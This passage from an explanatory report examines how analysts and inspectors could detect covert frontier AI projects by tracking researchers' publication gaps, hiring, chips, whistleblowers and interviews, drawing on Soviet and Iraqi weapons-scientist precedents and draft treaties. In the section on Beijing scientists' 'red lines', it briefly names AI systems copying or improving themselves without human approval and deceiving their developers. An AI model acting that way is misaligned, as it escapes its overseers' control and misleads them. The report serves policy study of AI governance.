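Looking for teams that fall silent together works better. Suppose nobody on a team of 30 is in the project, and each member has the same 2% chance of falling silent. If the silences are independent, the chance of five or more is 1 minus the sum of C(30, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(30−*k*) for *k* from 0 to 4, which is about 3 in 10,000.

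The 20,000 researchers would make up about 667 such teams, so an analyst who checked them all would expect about 0.2 false alarms. If the project had recruited eight people from one team, the analyst would have about a 94% chance of noticing at least five of them. But if it had recruited one person from each of 20 teams, the test would almost certainly miss them all.

A company publication ban breaks the assumption that team members stop publishing independently, because all 30 members of a team can stop at once for the same commercial reason. If that happened to just 1% of teams in a year, about seven of the 667 would set off a false alarm, more than 30 times the 0.2 expected under independence.

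This is a realistic worry in AI, because several leading companies now publish much less than they used to. Flyorov's physicists also stopped publishing for a shared reason, and in 1942 secret war work was a likely one. If an AI team stopped publishing in 2026, its members could have several shared reasons, most of them commercial.

When a team stops publishing, an analyst can get a better idea of why by comparing it with the rest of its company. If everyone has stopped, a new company policy is the obvious explanation. If only the specialists in very large training runs have stopped, the change is more informative, though the company may simply consider their work its most valuable.

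A hidden project can also weaken the test by letting its members publish minor papers. If half of the 16 members the test would have caught did this, the test would catch only 8, with the same 400 false alarms.

### Is it better to track people or chips?

Chips are easier to track than researchers, who have a right to privacy and can change their minds about a job. A few companies make advanced chips, sellers keep records, and large data centres need buildings and a lot of electricity. Some researchers also propose chips that can report their approximate location.

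Tracking chips is imperfect. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, Hashim and colleagues reported. Tracking chips also shows little about how they are used, since the same chips can serve a chatbot's customers or train a new model.

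Information about whom a lab hires can reveal some of its plans. For example, if a lab hires specialists in training models to write malicious code, outsiders learn more about its plans than they would from its electricity use. Hiring can also come months before a lab has anything to show. One argument in MIRI's discussion of covert AI projects is that few people know how to build frontier models, which makes each of their moves more informative.

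*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods by whether they need the suspected country's permission. Inspectors usually need permission to enter a data centre, but anyone can study public papers and profiles without it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which includes personnel among its ways of checking, discusses how hard it is to prove that something is *not* happening. A lab that shows an inspector every data centre it admits to having still can't easily prove that 20 former employees are not working somewhere else.

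The two kinds of evidence work best together. To continue the invented example, suppose half of the project's members last worked for an organisation that had made a large, unexplained chip purchase, as did 2% of other researchers. If an analyst kept only the alarms for researchers who met this condition, 8 of the 16 true alarms would remain, along with about 8 of the 400 false ones. Half the remaining alarms would be true, up from 4%, but the analyst would now miss 12 of the 20 members. The calculation again assumes independence, but a company that buys thousands of chips may well ban publication at the same time.

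### Privacy and discrimination

The main privacy objection is that monitoring 20,000 people to find 20 treats thousands of lawful careers as intelligence data. People post their work history to find jobs and collaborators, and few expect a government to search it for suspicious gaps. Some gaps come from illness or family trouble. European data-protection law also covers personal information that people have made public, so an analyst in Europe would need a legal basis for collecting it.

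Analysts can meet part of this objection by counting people instead of naming them. A report that a lab has lost a third of its specialists in large training runs is useful even without their names. Governments could also delete individual records quickly and forbid their use in visa or hiring decisions. But in a field this small, colleagues can often guess who was counted. If researchers learn about the monitoring, some will take down their profiles, which would make the data worse for everyone, including people who study migration.

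Discrimination is a more serious risk, because an analyst who worries about China may be tempted to flag people who studied there on weaker evidence. Suppose 57% of the 20,000 researchers in the example took their first degree in China, as in the Carnegie sample. Raising the false-alarm rate for them from 2% to 5% would wrongly flag about 340 more people. It could find at most four more members of the project, because the test had missed only four.

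Supporters of tracking can reply that three changes would remove the deliberate bias. The test should be based only on conduct, such as a sudden stop in publishing, apply the same threshold to everyone, and cover American and European projects, which can be just as secret as Chinese ones.

Some accidental bias would remain. Publication databases confuse people who share a name, as the odd affiliations in the study of DeepSeek's authors suggest, and many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. When a database assigns someone's new papers to a namesake, that person seems to have stopped publishing. An analyst should check the records by hand and measure the false-alarm rate separately for each group before anyone acts on a result. A flag should lead at most to a closer look at the lab, since the person has done nothing that needs explaining.

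## Could international agreements cover researchers as well as chips?

An international agreement could cover researchers in part. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect whistleblowers or pay specialists to do other work. But an agreement could not control what researchers know, and a state that wanted to hide a project could pick loyal staff and frighten the rest. No such agreement exists yet, and the one Britain is seeking does not mention the movement of researchers.

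Governments have tried both payments and interviews before, with scientists who made weapons.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay. In March 1992 Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Obolensk bioweapons institute, offered to work for the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

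Later that year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* explains that the aim was to keep weapons scientists at home and out of "troublesome proliferant countries". A smaller centre opened in Kyiv.

*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how American-funded projects worked. Scientists proposed civilian research, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety, and their own government had to approve it. US officials then checked that the project had no military use and that senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team. The centre paid the scientists directly, at $20 to $22 a day for senior staff, when the average Russian wage was about $4.

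By March 2001 the Moscow centre had received $283 million for projects, about 45% of it from the US government. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that by April 2011, when Russia was pulling out of the programme, the US government and other donors had contributed $1 billion and tens of thousands of experts had had the chance to do civilian research.

Evaluators mostly liked the programme. In 1996 the National Academies called it successful and modest in cost. In a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Western grants significantly reduced that willingness, but Russian grants did not. The survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and there is no reliable count of how many actually went to such countries. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Pentagon adviser Andrew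 Weber said about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had moved to countries suspected of seeking biological weapons.

The programme also had large gaps. In 2000, American-funded projects at the two centres employed about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, or between 9% and 22% of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Three-quarters of those employed spent four and a half months or less on the projects, and auditors could not ask what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not reach their staff.

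Scientists could also spread their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the danger had shifted towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national-security grounds.

The ISTC is a poor model for AI today because AI researchers are not desperate for money. It would become more relevant if an agreement stopped frontier development and put thousands of them out of work. Paying 5,000 people $350,000 each, about what a junior researcher earns at OpenAI or Anthropic, would cost $1.75 billion a year. That is more than the ISTC received in 17 years, not adjusted for inflation, but much less than governments and companies spend on data centres. Funding would not guarantee access, since a government could keep its most sensitive laboratory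 out of the scheme, as Russia did.

### Interviewing Iraqi weapons scientists

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 to look for banned weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections, and a commission under Hans Blix covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 430 key technical staff from its past nuclear programme and where they worked at the time. The agency interviewed 17 people of its choice, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. They first refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to be alone with the inspectors but wanted the interviews taped. Only two spoke in private and without a tape.

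Even so, the IAEA found that most of the interviews helped significantly in understanding what was left of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors could compare the answers with documents and what they saw at the sites.

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could not make anyone talk. Dawn reported that three Iraqis, two of them scientists, turned down private interviews on 25 January 2003. The United States wanted inspectors to take scientists and their families abroad, where they could speak more freely. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, would take only volunteers. "We are not going to abduct anybody," he said, according to TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported that Iraq refused to let its scientists go.

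The Iraq Inquiry recorded that Blix thought a long pattern of refusals would be hard to explain as "anything other than intimidation". He may well have been right, but after the invasion, American-led search teams found no active nuclear programme and no significant weapons stockpiles. People who live under a violent government have reasons to avoid foreign inspectors even when they have nothing to hide, so a refusal is weak evidence of a violation.

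Some of the people who did talk were also unreliable. According to the IAEA, Blix later criticised the American and British governments for trusting defectors who wanted regime change. One defector, code-named Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had invented his account of mobile bioweapons laboratories.

Inspectors in Iraq had the backing of the UN Security Council, and Iraq faced the threat of invasion. An AI inspector in China or the United States would have far less leverage. The inspector would also have less physical evidence to check researchers' answers against, because developing a research idea doesn't require a factory.

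### Why would an AI agreement need to cover people?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to test a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method can't be used to test what a researcher knows.

But controls on chips would leave a gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty intended to close it. The paper comes from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt development of AI far better than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's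 widely used H100 chips outside monitored sites.

A researcher can do a lot with 16 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher and colleagues also assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit of 10^24 calculations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today, or about 2.4 × 10^26.

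The draft therefore bans some research as well. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A state that recruited a foreign researcher to do banned work would break the treaty even if the chips were in another country. Researchers could still move to state-linked labs to do permitted work.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. The table below lists the main measures various authors have suggested for people.

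| Measure | What it could detect | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects, hidden chips, false declarations | Use a small, loyal team and tell each member little |
| Interviews with staff | The same violations, through inconsistent answers | Coach or threaten the staff |
| Declarations of key staff and their jobs | Specialists who disappear from known labs | Leave them off the list or give them cover jobs |
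| Auditors in labs, and signed statements from staff | Banned work at a declared lab | Move the work to an undeclared one |
| Limits on research, with checks on training code | New methods that nobody should have developed | Use the methods only on hidden chips |

### Would whistleblowers and interviews work?

Governments could introduce these two measures soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both as feasible within a year, while several technical methods need longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them as two of six separate layers of checks. The other four are national intelligence work and three kinds of chip monitoring.

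Both measures depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. With a team of 20, that chance falls to 18%. If the state also picked the 20 for loyalty, and each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting, it falls to 2%. These figures are probably too high because they assume independence, and a threat against one employee's family would probably silence colleagues as well.

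Baker and colleagues suggest making it harder to silence staff by having labs regularly send them to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the state could not tell who had reported something. During the visit, employees could read their employer's declarations about their work and say whether they were true. A state could still send impostors, but inspectors could test whether visitors knew what their supposed job required.

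Scher and colleagues' draft would instead let a researcher's home state oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors. That protects researchers from the inspectors but exposes them to their own government, which was the difficulty in Iraq. The inspected state also has reason to worry that a foreign expert could learn valuable secrets by questioning its best researchers. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a list that both sides had agreed on.

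The number of interviews would be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them for two hours a year would take 10,000 hours annually, about the working time of six inspectors, not counting travel and preparation.

Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, Scher notes. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) sought anonymity, so it may matter less than one would expect. But people who stay anonymous are less likely to become case studies, and anonymity may matter more to an employee in a police state, who has more to fear than losing a job.

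The draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. This could save lives, but a rival state might see it as a way for other governments to recruit its best engineers. A 1992 US law mixed security with recruitment in a similar way, offering up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology. An agreement could reduce the suspicion by sending whistleblowers to a neutral country, or by barring them from frontier work for a time. Asylum also gives people a reason to invent violations, so inspectors would need other evidence before they acted on a report.

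### Could inspectors keep track of key researchers?

A declaration would give inspectors a list of people to track, as Iraq's did. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could monitor the jobs of researchers who had worked on restricted topics. If 15 specialists in large training runs left a declared lab and no other lab reported hiring them, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone.

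Deciding who belongs on the list is difficult. Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. A state could easily evade a short list by training people who are not on it, while a long list would put tens of thousands of people under supervision, most of whom will never work on a frontier model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* pointed out in 2024 that a state could also do the work at an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer.

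Auditors could be stationed at known labs, much as American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. This would be cheap, but Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It might still deter a company whose managers feared prosecution for signing a false statement.

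Checks on monitored chips can also reveal hidden research. If inspectors found an undeclared method in the code for a large training run, they would know that someone had developed it secretly. A state could avoid this by training on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it gets worse as AI does more of the research. A hidden project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, so there would be few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers.

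Governments could also misuse these measures. Scher warns of political repression and excessive surveillance, and a register of important researchers would help a government stop them from leaving. The draft treaty forbids states from punishing whistleblowers by restricting their movement, which could conflict with China's power to bar citizens from leaving the country on security grounds.

### Where do governments stand?

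Governments are discussing much weaker agreements than these. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
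3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions researchers, but the second and third would be hard to achieve if staff could not speak to outside experts. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so protection for staff could still become part of the proposal.

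The institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

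Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Both countries belong to the G20, as does Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates does not, so Abu Dhabi's labs would be outside the compact unless the UAE joined separately.

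State-linked labs have accepted voluntary rules before. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies and institutes promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and G42 signed, as did China's Zhipu, but DeepSeek did not. The agreement does not provide for inspections or penalties.

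### What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed?

Scientists have gone further than governments, partly because their proposals aren't binding. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers. The state-backed Beijing Academy of AI helped organise the meeting. Later that year, in Venice, participants called for research on how states could check each other's compliance.

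Researchers from both sides have also published together. In 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, whose authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in Canada and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan in China.

These contacts have not clearly changed any decision at a frontier lab. Burnham's warning about AI that improves itself resembles the first of the Beijing red lines, but many people had raised that danger independently. The dialogues have at least given scientists on both sides people they can call and a shared list of dangers, which could save time if governments decided to negotiate.

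### Do researchers who move spread safety or capability?

One view is that mobile researchers make an agreement more likely. Someone who has worked in both countries can explain each side's fears to the other, and can bring testing habits from a careful lab to a less careful one. The dialogues support this, since Yao was a professor at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004 and Zhang worked for Microsoft for many years. Scientists have also set limits on their own work before. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California adopted voluntary rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

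The opposing view is that when researchers move, capabilities spread faster than safety practices. A lab can use a better training method at once and has good reason to. A safety test may delay a release, so a newcomer who recommends one has to persuade the management. Much safety research is already public, while the most valuable training methods are secret, so the new employer gains more from what the recruit knows about training. Some knowledge improves both capability and safety. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

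Yao's career supports both views. He has helped lead the safety dialogues, and he founded an elite computer-science class at Tsinghua whose graduates include Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist.

The second view seems more plausible for a typical engineer who moves between frontier labs, because the new employer is usually paying for capability. An agreement could change what employers pay for. For example, if it required labs to pass independent tests before releasing a model, they would have a reason to recruit people who had run such tests elsewhere.
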